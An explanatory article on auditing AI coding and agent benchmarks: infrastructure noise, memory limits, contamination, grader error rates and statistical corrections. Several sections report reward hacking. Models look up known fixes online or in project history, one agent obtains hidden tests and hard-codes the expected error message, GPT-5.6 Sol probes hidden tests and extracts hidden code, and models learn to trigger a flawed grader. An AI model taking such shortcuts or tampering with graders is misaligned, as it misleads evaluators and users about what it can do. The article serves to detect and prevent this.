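A coding task needs the right versions of the programming language and every library the project uses. The harness usually packs these into a container, a sealed copy of a working system that it starts afresh for each run. If a library is missing, the tests stop before checking anything. OpenAI notes that some tests in the original SWE-bench could fail on a different operating system or version of Python even when the solution was correct.

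Some tests are flaky, meaning they sometimes pass and sometimes fail on the same code, for instance because they depend on timing. If a repair has to pass 100 tests, and each one fails at random once in 1,000 runs, a correct repair fails with probability 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%.

Evaluators can look for flaky tests by running the reference solution repeatedly, but a few runs aren't enough. A test that fails 5% of the time has a 60% chance of passing ten runs in a row, and evaluators need 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it fail. Rerunning only the rejected submissions until they pass is a poor substitute, because it also gives wrong programs that behave unpredictably extra chances to pass.

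The harness must also be able to read the model's output, and it may miss a correct answer saved under an unexpected file name. A model can also run out of tokens or time halfway through a correct solution.

METR runs each of its software tasks six times, for about 1,000 runs in all. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, this should take about a day, but METR often has to restart runs because the infrastructure breaks or a task needs fixing. Afterwards, METR also checks whether the model had enough tokens and searches for cheating, so the whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

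The evaluator should decide beforehand which faults justify a new attempt. A lost network connection clearly does, but a crash that the model caused by filling the disk probably doesn't, since a user would have run into the same problem.

### How memory limits change a score

When Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, a version of the command-line benchmark from the first section, its scores didn't match the official leaderboard. As many as 6% of the tasks were failing because of container errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability (*Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, 2026).

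Terminal-Bench recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Container software reserves a set amount of each resource for a run and kills the run at a separately set ceiling. Anthropic had set both the reserved amount and the ceiling to the recommended amount, so a momentary spike in memory use could end a run that would otherwise have succeeded. The official leaderboard uses a service that tolerates such spikes.

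Anthropic then tried six settings, from this strict one to no ceiling at all, with the same Claude model, harness and tasks:

| Ceiling | Infrastructure errors | Score compared with the strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount | 5.8% | – |
| Three times that amount | 2.1% | About 2 points higher, within the range of chance |
| None | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

Increasing memory up to three times the recommended amount mainly prevented crashes. It barely affected the score, because most of the runs that had crashed would have failed anyway. Increasing memory further reduced errors by only another 1.6 percentage points but raised the score by almost 4, so more than half of that gain must have come from runs that would otherwise have finished without an error but failed the task.

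In one Terminal-Bench task, an AI model must fit a Bayesian network, a type of statistical model. Some AI models start by installing Python's usual data-science packages and, under a tight memory limit, run out of memory before writing any code. Others write the mathematics from scratch and stay within the limit. Failing the first approach is fair if the task's author wants to measure memory-efficient programming, but then the task statement should mention the limit.

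The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory. Anthropic ran 227 of them ten times each and found that giving them five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points. The effect went in the same direction for several Claude models, but Anthropic didn't test other companies' models rigorously. Its engineers also noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, probably because the model responds more slowly when demand is high, though they didn't measure this.

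Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify the reserved amount of computing resources and the ceiling separately, far enough apart to prevent accidental crashes but close enough that the score is about the same at either. It advises readers to be sceptical of leads below 3 percentage points unless they know the set-ups matched.

Chance adds to this uncertainty. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified for *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. A score from a single run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. The standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature 0, the setting that should make a model's output most predictable. If two equally good models each have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of about 2.1 points (1.5 × √2). Averaging ten runs of each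 model lowers this to about 0.7. Averaging doesn't help with a memory limit that is too tight, because the limit affects every run.

### Repairing CORE-Bench

CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of a scientific paper. In the hardest version, the agent receives the paper's code and must install the software the code needs, run the code and answer questions about the results. The benchmark is part of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which is meant to compare models fairly by giving them the same scaffold, the part of the harness that supplies a model with tools and returns their output to it.

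In December 2025 the leaderboard's team revised its results for Claude Opus 4.5 after the researcher Nicholas Carlini ran the model in a different scaffold and found faults in the grading. The leaderboard page, *CORE-Bench Hard*, gives three scores for the model:

| Scaffold | Grading | Score |
|---|---|---|
| CORE-Agent, the team's standard scaffold | Automatic | 42.2% |
| Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool | Automatic | 77.8% |
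| Claude Code | Corrected by hand | 95.5% |

The larger gain came from the scaffold. The team's account, *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, suggests that Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work with Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may hold back a stronger model. The older Claude Opus 4.1 scored 51% with CORE-Agent and only 42% with Claude Code, so Claude Code isn't better for every model. Because a shared scaffold can favour some models over others, a published score should always name the scaffold.

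The rest of the gain came from correcting false failures. To allow for small variations in the results, the team had run each task three times by hand and calculated a 95% prediction interval, the range in which a further result should fall. With three results, the usual formula is

mean ± 4.30 × *s* × √(1 + 1/3),

where *s* is their standard deviation. If the results are 0.84, 0.85 and 0.86, *s* is 0.01 and the grader accepts anything from about 0.80 to 0.90. But if all three are exactly 0.85, *s* is zero, and the grader rejects 0.8500001. Some CORE-Bench answers failed for this reason, and others because the question allowed more than one reading.

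The team regraded eight answers as correct. It also removed a task that had become impossible because the paper's code downloads a dataset from an address that no longer works. These counts don't quite match the scores, which correspond to 35 of 45 tasks before the corrections and 42 of 44 after them, a gain of seven passes instead of eight.

Only Opus 4.5 has a corrected score on the leaderboard, so its 95.5% isn't comparable with the other models' results. The corrections covered only answers that the grader had rejected, and it may have accepted some wrong answers. Also, an interval from just three results can be very wide.

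When the team built CORE-Bench, the best agents scored about 20%, and few of these faults were noticeable. Stronger agents revealed them by finding correct methods the team hadn't foreseen.

### Answers within the model's reach

Many coding benchmarks use bugs that developers have already fixed, so the fix already exists. If the container includes the project's full history, that history may contain the fix. With internet access, the agent can look for the fix on the project's website. Sometimes the evaluator forgets to remove or protect a file that contains the answer.

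*Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a study by Jain from Cursor, a company that makes AI coding software, measured how often this happens. A language model read the transcripts of Claude Opus 4.8's attempts at the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, without knowing which had passed. It judged that the agent had found the repair on the public web in 57% of the attempts and in the project's history in 9%. Of the successful attempts, 63% had retrieved the repair instead of working it out.

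Cursor then removed the later history and blocked most internet access, and ran the tests again:

| Benchmark | Model | Open set-up | Closed set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | 87.1% | 73.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Composer 2.5, Cursor's own model | 74.7% | 54.0% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.2% | 82.0% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% |
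| SWE-bench Multilingual | Claude Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.3% | 76.1% |

On SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages, Opus 4.8's lead over the older Opus 4.6 shrank from about 15 points to 6. Composer 2.5 scored higher than Opus 4.6 in the open set-up but lower in the closed one.

Retrieval was much more common than the fall in scores suggests. On SWE-Bench Pro, Opus 4.8 retrieved the answer in 63% of its passes, which account for about 55 points of its 87.1% score. Closing off the answers lowered its score by only 14 points, so the model evidently could solve about three-quarters of those tasks without looking up the answer. Subtracting every retrieved answer would have given a score of about 32%, far below the 73% that the model achieved in the closed set-up.

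Cursor has an interest in these results because Jain uses them to argue for private benchmarks such as Cursor's. However, Cursor's own model had the largest gap on SWE-Bench Pro. The containers also predated a change by SWE-bench's maintainers that removed later history. Without the internet, an agent can't consult ordinary documentation either, so some of the drop may come from losing legitimate help. The size of the gap also depended on the prompt. Agents looked for the answers more often when told to keep working without stopping.

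A model can also take a shortcut by changing what the grader measures instead of doing the task. If the task is to make a program faster, and the grader reads the running time from a file the model can edit, the model can pass by editing that file and leaving the program as it was. It can also fit its code to the tests. One agent in Jain's study obtained the hidden test files and wrote into its code the exact error message they checked for.

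Some models take shortcuts far more often than others, which can distort comparisons between them. According to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, the security company Gray Swan measured rates from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan used its own test scenarios, so evaluators can't use these rates to correct scores on other benchmarks.

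### Closing off the shortcuts

Cursor deletes the project's history before the agent starts and replaces it with a single entry containing the current code. It restores the original history only for grading, in case the tests need it. It also blocks network access by default, except to sites from which the agent can install software packages.

These restrictions can cause false failures, because a task that downloads data will stop working. The task author should put the data in the container and confirm that the reference solution still passes with the network closed. Some evaluations are meant to test how well an agent searches documentation or a project's history, and for these, new or private tasks are a better remedy than removing the tools.

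Grading should happen in a separate, clean environment. The harness copies out only the submission, places it in a fresh container and adds the tests there, so any changes the model made to the tests or the grading software don't affect the grade. SWE-bench works roughly this way, and so does the separate proof checker in the previous section. A clean environment doesn't help if the model copied the answer into its submission.

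Someone also has to read the transcripts, because they can reveal shortcuts that the evaluator didn't think to block. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious runs, and several people review those runs before deciding whether to change the score. Reviewers may still miss some cheating, and a run with undetected cheating counts as an ordinary success.

### Solutions learned in training

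Contamination is harder to deal with, because a model trained on the solution doesn't need to look it up. OpenAI tested for this in its February 2026 study of SWE-bench Verified, using GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. For each task, GPT-5 had the description, the developers' fix and the hidden tests, and up to 15 turns to try different ways of getting the model to recall them.

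After each turn, a model judge rated how much specific information about the task had appeared, on a scale from "none" to "strong". For the strong cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't given away too much itself. People then reviewed the strong examples that OpenAI published, which came from all three models:

- GPT-5.2 received the task's identifier and part of a sentence saying that Django shouldn't query its database when the username is missing. It reproduced the repair, including a check for a missing password that the hint didn't mention.
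- Claude Opus 4.5 received a description of a change to the astronomy library Astropy. It named the file and function and quoted a comment and the code beneath it word for word.
- Gemini 3 Flash received only a task's identifier. It gave details of the bug report, the corrected pattern for checking usernames and the line numbers of the change.

The Gemini example is the most convincing, because nothing in the question could have led the model to the answer. The Claude example is weaker evidence that the model had seen the developers' repair. Claude quoted lines that the repair deleted, so they come from the old code, which is public and which every model receives when it attempts the task. The quote shows that Claude had learned Astropy's code, but not necessarily the benchmark's solution.

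OpenAI concludes that each of the models was trained on at least some of the problems and solutions. It doesn't report what share of the 500 tasks this affects, or how much it raises any model's score. A model might also reproduce a repair only under persistent questioning by another model that already has the repair, and not when working on the task normally. A model that fails to reproduce a repair may still have been trained on it, and may retain a useful detail, such as the name of a function, without the full text.

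The effect on a score depends on how many tasks the model remembers and how many of those it would have solved anyway. If it remembers a share *c* of the tasks, and memory raises its pass rate on them from *s* to *m*, its score rises by

*c* × (*m* − *s*).

For example, a model might remember 30% of the tasks and pass 95% of those as a result. If it would have passed 70% of them without remembering them, its overall score rises by 7.5 points. If they are difficult and it would have passed only 20%, its score rises by 22.5 points. OpenAI found evidence that models do better on problems they have seen, but its questioning didn't measure the share of tasks remembered (*c*) or either pass rate.

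Evaluators can estimate the effect more directly by comparing scores on old tasks with scores on new ones of similar difficulty, as Epoch AI does with the held-out part of FrontierMath. CORE-Bench's designers prepared a second set of papers for this kind of test. The papers are public, but the designers haven't revealed which ones they chose.

OpenAI recommends keeping solutions out of training data by password-protecting benchmark files and marking them with a canary string, a unique sequence of characters that lets developers find and remove the files. Neither measure helps much with SWE-bench, because its repairs also appear in the projects' own code and release notes. When OpenAI questioned models about SWE-Bench Pro, it found fewer and milder cases of contamination than with SWE-bench, and no model reproduced a complete repair word for word. That was one reason OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench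 Pro until its July audit.

### Three results for GPT-5.6 Sol

When evaluators find that a model has cheated, they have to decide how to score the run. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher cheating rate than for any public model it had tested with the same harness. METR defines cheating as getting a better result by exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment or using strategies that the task doesn't allow. In one task, the model used its intermediate submissions to find out about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

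METR was measuring the model's 50% time horizon. For each task, METR estimates how long a human expert would take, then fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from that time. The horizon is the length of task at which the predicted chance is 50%. One way to write such a curve is

*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*),

where *t* is the human time, *h* is the horizon and *b* controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR scored the runs with cheating:

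| Runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The numbers are so far apart because when a model passes most of the longest tasks, the horizon becomes very sensitive to its pass rate on them. Suppose that *b* is 0.6 and the longest tasks take 16 hours. If the model passes 45% of those tasks, the formula gives a horizon of about 11 hours. If it passes 85%, the horizon is about 290 hours, which is an extrapolation from the fitted curve to tasks far longer than any in the test.

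Each way of scoring also makes an assumption about what the model could have done without cheating. Counting cheating as failure assumes the model couldn't have solved the task. This can understate its ability, as with the tasks whose answers Opus 4.8 looked up, most of which it could solve itself. Counting cheating as success treats finding the answer as equivalent to doing the work. Excluding the runs with cheating assumes the model would have done about as well on them as on similar tasks where it didn't cheat, which is doubtful if it cheats mainly when stuck. Excluding them also left METR with no data for several long tasks that mattered most to the estimate.

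METR doesn't consider any of the three horizons a robust measurement, and it regards any horizon above 16 hours as unreliable with this set of tasks. The 11.3-hour estimate depends on which runs METR recognised as cheating and on counting all of those as failures, and its interval extends to 40 hours. The 71-hour estimate has an interval so wide that it is of little use, and the 270-hour estimate is far above the 16-hour limit.

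The evaluator should fix the rule before seeing any results, because otherwise it could choose whichever number suited its purpose. A developer advertising the model would prefer 270 hours, while one hoping to stay below a safety threshold would prefer 11.3. METR already had a standard rule, so 11.3 hours is the figure to compare with its earlier results, despite the uncertainty. The evaluator must also define cheating in advance, and the task statement should make clear what the model may not do. METR notes that the wording of the instructions can affect how often models cheat.

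The best way to find out what the model can do is to close the loophole and run the task again, as Cursor did for the coding benchmarks. METR instead judged the risk from benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the general trend in AI progress. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol wasn't far ahead of other leading models and couldn't fully automate AI research. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication, but METR says this review didn't change its conclusions.

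Time horizons can also shift when nobody has cheated. In January, METR (2026) introduced a new set of tasks and new software for running them, which raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55% and lowered its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%. Because METR changed both at once, these figures don't show how much each contributed.

METR published its next set of measurements on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes capabilities as "getting harder to measure". The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. Longer tasks reduce the need to extrapolate, but the evaluator still needs a rule for runs in which the model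 cheats.

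## Auditing a grader and correcting the score

An evaluator can find many of the faults described so far by testing the grader, which costs little compared with running the models. These tests also provide the grader's error rates, which are needed to estimate a model's solve rate from its pass rate.

### The audit in order

Steps 1 to 4 use submissions whose correct verdict the evaluator already knows, so they can take place before any model attempts a task.

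1. Run the reference solution through the complete harness. It must pass.
2. Submit nothing: a blank answer, unchanged code or an agent that takes no action. It must fail.
3. Submit work that is deliberately wrong, including near misses and attempts to tamper with the grader. It must fail.
4. Submit correct work in a different form from the reference. It must pass.
5. Run the models, then draw one random sample from the passes and another from the failures.
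6. Have reviewers judge each sampled submission before they see the grader's verdict.
7. Settle the disagreements, repair or remove the broken tasks, and repeat steps 1 to 4.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, turned similar checks into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. Under the checklist, a task is valid if an agent can complete it when, and only when, the agent has the ability the benchmark measures. Grading is valid if an attempt passes when, and only when, the agent has completed the task. The researchers applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks and found that seven had invalid tasks, seven had invalid grading, and all ten had gaps in how they reported results.

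### Submissions that must pass

The reference solution should go through every stage, from the starting container to the recorded verdict, because any of them can be faulty. If a task depends on something outside the evaluator's control, the solution should be rerun regularly after publication. OSWorld, a benchmark of computer use, has 46 tasks in the Chrome browser, and Zhu and colleagues found that changes to real websites had broken 13 of them. Many of its graders look for particular web page elements, which can disappear when a site changes its layout. The researchers report that the broken tasks lowered a leading open-source agent's score on the Chrome tasks by 28 percentage points, the largest drop that 13 broken tasks out of 46 could cause. Regular reference runs would detect such changes, and stored copies of the websites would prevent them.

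The reference run shows only that one correct submission passes. To find out whether the grader is too strict, the evaluator needs to test it on other correct submissions. For short answers, these can be rewrites like the ones in Xin's audit. For code, they can be repairs by developers who haven't seen the original fix. For an agent, they should cover every end state that satisfies the request. If a customer asks for the cheapest flight on a certain day and two flights cost the same, booking either one should pass.

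### Submissions that must fail

τ-bench, the predecessor of the customer-service benchmark τ²-bench, shows why an agent that does nothing is worth testing. In its airline section, 38% of the tasks contain a request that the agent can't grant, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The correct outcome is an unchanged booking database, and the grader counts that as success. Zhu and colleagues tested an agent that returned only empty responses, and it passed 38% of the tasks. An agent based on GPT-4o passed 35%, so it must have failed some of the tasks that required no action.

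Turning down a forbidden request is a skill, and deleting these tasks would mean no longer testing it. The grader could instead require the agent to explain to the customer why the change is impossible. Reporting separate scores for possible and impossible requests would also help. If the benchmark keeps a single score, readers also need to see the score of an agent that does nothing.

Another 2% of the airline tasks require a piece of text from the database, and the grader accepts any reply that contains it, so an agent that prints the whole database passes these tasks too. In the retail section, 6% of tasks are impossible requests and 3.6% have this text-matching fault.

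The evaluator should design other wrong submissions around the grader's likely weak points. KernelBench, a benchmark of programs for graphics processors, compares each program's output with a reference on random inputs. The numbers in the inputs varied, but their shapes and layout in memory stayed the same, so programs that fail on other shapes could pass. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this raised the measured share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points. Badly chosen inputs can also make a test useless. ReLU returns zero for every negative number, so a program that always returns zero will pass every test that uses only negative inputs.

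An agent can also tamper with the grader. SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, kept its tests in a password-protected archive on the computer where the agent worked. The password stopped the agent from reading the tests, but the agent could still list the files and overwrite them. It could replace each test with one that always passes and score 100% without doing any of the jobs.

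Trial runs can expose faults that nobody thought to test for. CVE-Bench measures whether agents can exploit known weaknesses in web applications. In trial runs, agents kept succeeding at one type of attack, in which the application has to contact a forbidden server. The agents could contact the server themselves, and blocking this lowered success rates by 10%. For another type of attack, the grader looked for a pause command in the database's log without checking that the database had run it, which inflated scores by 32.5 points. The checklist recommends looking for odd patterns like these. If agents fail easy tasks, the tasks may be impossible, and if they succeed only on hard ones, there may be a shortcut.

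### Reviewing passes as well as failures

To find out how often the grader is wrong about models' work, people have to grade a sample of real submissions by hand, because prepared submissions can't show this.

An audit that covers only failures can raise the score but never lower it, because every error it finds turns a fail into a pass. Suppose a model solves 600 of 1,000 tasks, and the grader rejects 60 of the correct submissions and accepts 60 of the wrong ones. The errors cancel, so the pass rate equals the true solve rate of 60%. Correcting only the false failures would raise the score to 66%, and correcting only the false passes would lower it to 54%, so either correction alone would make an accurate score wrong. The repair of CORE-Bench in the previous section covered only rejected answers, so it could have left the score too high.

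The samples should be random. Submissions picked because they look suspicious deserve a review too, but the evaluator should leave them out of the error rates, because more of them will be misgraded. Sampling one submission from each of many tasks is also better than sampling several from each of a few, since a faulty test tends to misgrade every submission to its task.

Reviewers who know that a submission failed will look for a mistake, and they may find one that doesn't matter. Reviewers should therefore judge whether a submission is correct from the task statement and the submission alone. The engineers in OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro worked in a similar way, and sent disagreements and uncertain cases for further review.

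When two reviewers check each submission, a third can settle most disagreements. If experts still disagree after discussing a submission, the task probably has more than one defensible reading, and the evaluator should count the task as broken instead of recording a grader error. Reviewers also make mistakes. If they wrongly reject 3% of correct submissions, they will report about three false passes for every 100 submissions the grader passes, even when the grader is perfect.

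### How grading errors change the score

Let *p* be the solve rate, *s* the share of right submissions that the grader accepts, and *f* the share of wrong submissions that it accepts. The false-failure rate is 1 − *s*, and the false-pass rate is *f*. A share *p* of all submissions is right, and the grader accepts *s* of those, which adds *sp* to the pass rate. The other 1 − *p* are wrong, and the grader accepts *f* of those, which adds *f*(1 − *p*). The pass rate *q* is therefore

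*q* = *sp* + *f*(1 − *p*).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses this relation to correct model judges' scores, but the relation applies to any pass-or-fail grader. The table shows a grader with *s* = 0.90 and *f* = 0.15.

| Solve rate | Pass rate | Share of passes that are wrong | Share of failures that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | 40% | 3% |
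| 60% | 60% | 10% | 15% |
| 90% | 82.5% | 2% | 51% |

At a solve rate of 60% the two kinds of error cancel, and the score is correct although one pass in ten is false. In general, they cancel when

*p* = *f* / (*f* + 1 − *s*).

A grader's wrong acceptances and wrong rejections cancel out at one level of true accuracy. The pass rate is too high for models below that level and too low for models above it. In Lee and colleagues' example, a judge accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, so the errors cancel out at a true accuracy of 75%.

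The errors also shrink the differences between models. Because *q* = *f* + (*s* − *f*)*p*, the pass rate rises by *s* − *f* times any gain in the solve rate. When a model's solve rate rises 30 points, from 60% to 90%, its pass rate rises 22.5 points, from 60% to 82.5%. Pass rates from this grader range from about 15% for a model that solves nothing to about 90% for one that solves everything.

Solving the equation for *p* gives the correction:

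*p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

A pass rate of 82.5% is corrected to (0.825 − 0.15) / 0.75, or 90%. Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It works only if the grader accepts right submissions clearly more often than wrong ones. As *s* − *f* approaches zero, the division magnifies small errors in *q*, *s* or *f*.

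### A direct estimate from the model's own submissions

The audit of passes and failures gives a more direct estimate. Let *a* be the share of passes that are wrong and *b* the share of failures that are right. Then

*p* = *q*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *q*)*b*.

Suppose a model passes 700 of 1,000 tasks. Reviewers check 100 of the passes and find 8 wrong submissions, then check 100 of the failures and find 20 right ones. The estimated solve rate is 0.70 × 0.92 + 0.30 × 0.20, or 70.4%. The same counts give the grader's error rates. Right submissions that passed make up 64.4% of the total, so the grader accepted 64.4 / 70.4, or 91%, of the right work. Wrong submissions that passed make up 5.6% of the total, so it accepted 5.6 / 29.6, or 19%, of the wrong work.

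If the reviewers check a plain random sample instead, the evaluator can subtract the net error from the score. Suppose 200 random submissions include 14 false passes and 6 false failures. The grader has passed 8 too many, or 4% of the sample, so a pass rate of 70% becomes 66%. Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that in large samples it gives more precise estimates than the Rogan–Gladen formula. The paper also derives a more efficient version, which replaces each verdict with the chance that the submission is right, as the direct estimate does.

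A drawback of the direct estimate is that *a* and *b* depend on the model as well as the grader. In the table above, the grader's own rates are the same in every row, but the share of passes that are wrong falls from 40% to 2% as the model improves. Suppose an evaluator measured *a* = 10% and *b* = 15% on the model that solves 60% of the tasks, then applied them to the model that solves 90%. The estimate for the stronger model would be 77%, which is further from the true 90% than the uncorrected score of 82.5%.

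Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan–Gladen formula for this reason. If the grader's verdict depends only on whether a submission is right, *s* and *f* stay the same when the share of right submissions changes. An evaluator could then measure them once and use them for every model.

### How uncertain the correction is

Finding 8 false passes in a sample of 100 doesn't mean that exactly 8% of all passes are false. A standard interval for a share *a* found in a sample of *n* is the Wilson interval,

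[*a* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*a*(1 − *a*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 8 in 100, it runs from roughly 4% to 15%. If the reviewers had found no false passes at all, the upper end would still be nearly 4%.

These intervals assume that the 100 verdicts are independent. If the sample came from 20 tasks with five runs each, and the grader misgraded either all five runs of a task or none, the 100 verdicts would carry only about as much information as 20 independent ones. The interval would then run from about 2% to 28%.

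A corrected score should include the uncertainty from the audit as well as from the choice of tasks. For the Rogan–Gladen formula, Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance

[*q*(1 − *q*)/*n* + *p*²*s*(1 − *s*)/*m*₁ + (1 − *p*)²*f*(1 − *f*)/*m*₀] / (*s* − *f*)²,

where *n* is the number of submissions that the grader marked, and *m*₁ and *m*₀ are the numbers of right and wrong submissions in the audit. The margin of error is 1.96 times the square root of this, before small adjustments that Lee and colleagues make for limited samples.

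The table compares four ways of estimating a solve rate of 60% with the grader from the earlier example. Each of the last three uses 200 hand-graded submissions.

| Method | 95% margin |
|---|---|
| Raw pass rate on 1,000 submissions | ±3.0 points |
| Rogan–Gladen formula, after an audit of 100 right and 100 wrong submissions | ±7.2 points |
| Direct estimate, after an audit of 100 passes and 100 failures | ±5.0 points |
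| 200 random submissions graded by hand, with no automated grader | ±6.8 points |

The raw pass rate has the narrowest margin only because it is calculated as if every verdict were correct. For this grader, the formula does slightly worse than using the hand grades alone. The formula becomes worthwhile with a better grader or a larger audit, or when the evaluator can reuse *s* and *f*. For ten models, the direct estimate would need 2,000 hand grades, while the formula might need only 200.

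Choosing the audit sample carefully also helps. The uncertainty in *s* contributes to the variance in proportion to *p*², so for a strong model most of the audited submissions should be right ones. With a solve rate of 90% and the same grader, the best division of 200 hand grades is about 177 right submissions and 23 wrong ones. Reviewers don't know in advance which submissions are right, so Lee and colleagues suggest starting with a pilot of about 10 of each and using the results to plan the rest.

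### When error rates differ between models

Using the same *s* and *f* for every model is risky. Suppose models A and B both solve 60% of the tasks, and the grader accepts 90% of their right answers. It accepts 15% of A's wrong answers but 25% of B's, perhaps because B explains its mistakes more persuasively. A then scores 60% and B scores 64%. If the evaluator measured *s* and *f* on A and uses them for both models, the formula leaves A at 60% but raises B to (0.64 − 0.15) / 0.75, or about 65%, so B's false lead grows from 4 points to more than 5.

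In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found a much larger error of this kind on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark covering many academic subjects. He compared Google's Gemma 3 12B with Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B in mathematics and biology and knew the true accuracy of both. The table shows Gemma's lead in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge and 95% intervals in brackets. The last row uses PPI++, a form of prediction-powered inference that gives the judge's verdicts less weight when they are less informative.

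| Estimate of Gemma's lead | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw verdicts | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared rates | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate rates | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++, separate labels | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

In biology, Gemma was better than Qwen, but the raw verdicts put it well behind, and the correction with shared rates put it 33 points behind. Neither interval came near the true difference. The judge barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones (*s* − *f* was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen), and no correction made up for this. Measuring the rates separately removed most of the bias but gave an interval too wide to be useful. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but exaggerated its lead,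 and its interval also missed the true value.

Fiedler recommends measuring *s* − *f* for each model and reporting the difference between models with an interval. If the interval excludes zero, the evaluator shouldn't use shared rates. An interval that includes zero doesn't prove that shared rates are safe, though. In mathematics, the interval included zero, but the shared correction still gave Qwen a clear lead when the two models were practically tied. It is safer to audit every model separately, or at least the models whose ranking matters.

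### Broken tasks and the highest possible score

Correction formulas can't fix the score on a broken task. If the task statement has two reasonable readings, or the data it needs no longer exist, nobody can say what a correct submission would be, so *s* and *f* have no clear meaning for that task.

A task that fails every submission also limits the score. If this is true of 10% of the tasks, no model can score above 90%. More generally, if a share *k* of tasks fails everything and *p* is the solve rate on the others, the pass rate is

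*q* = (1 − *k*)[*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)].

With *k* = 0.10 and the grader from the earlier example, a perfect model would score only 81%. More runs won't fix this, because every run includes the same broken tasks. They would only narrow the interval around the wrong number.

Such a ceiling also makes a model's improvement look smaller than it is. Suppose the ceiling is 90% and a model's score rises from 80% to 85%. The model has gained half of the 10 points it could still gain, but measured against 100%, it seems to have removed only a quarter of its failures, which fell from 20% to 15%.

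The evaluator can estimate the ceiling, the highest score a model can earn fairly, by reviewing a random sample of tasks and counting those that can't be passed by following the instructions. A model can still score above the ceiling if it passes broken tasks by guessing or remembering what their tests require, as models did on SWE-Bench Pro. A score above the estimate suggests either that this happened or that the reviewers mistook some sound tasks for broken ones.

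### Random and systematic errors

All the formulas that use a fixed *s* and *f* assume that the chance of a grading error depends only on whether the submission is right. Cai and colleagues make the same assumption in their corrections for training, but acknowledge that real errors can depend on the content of a response.

An evaluator can look for systematic errors by dividing the audit sample into groups. Suppose reviewers find 8 false passes among 100 wrong submissions, and 7 of them are among the 20 longest. The overall false-pass rate is 8%, but it is 35% for long submissions and about 1% for the others. A model that writes long answers would gain from this, and correcting its score with the average rate would leave most of the gain in place. Comparing false-pass rates by model, subject and answer format is also worthwhile. The groups will be small, so a difference between them is a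 reason to collect more labels before drawing a conclusion.

The distinction also matters when developers use a grader to reward a model in training. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which a program can always grade correctly, and deliberately added errors to the grader. Moderate random errors slowed learning but had little effect on the final result. When the grader rejected every correct answer written in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese.

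False passes did more damage when a model could learn to trigger them. When the grader accepted any response containing the word "python", one model learned to write imitation code followed by an arbitrary number. Gupta and Joshi report that its accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% after training with a correct grader. A grader's initial error rate was a poor predictor of the harm it did. A grader that accepted answers slightly too high or too low did less harm than one that accepted errors in only one direction, even though the one-sided grader accepted fewer wrong answers at the start.

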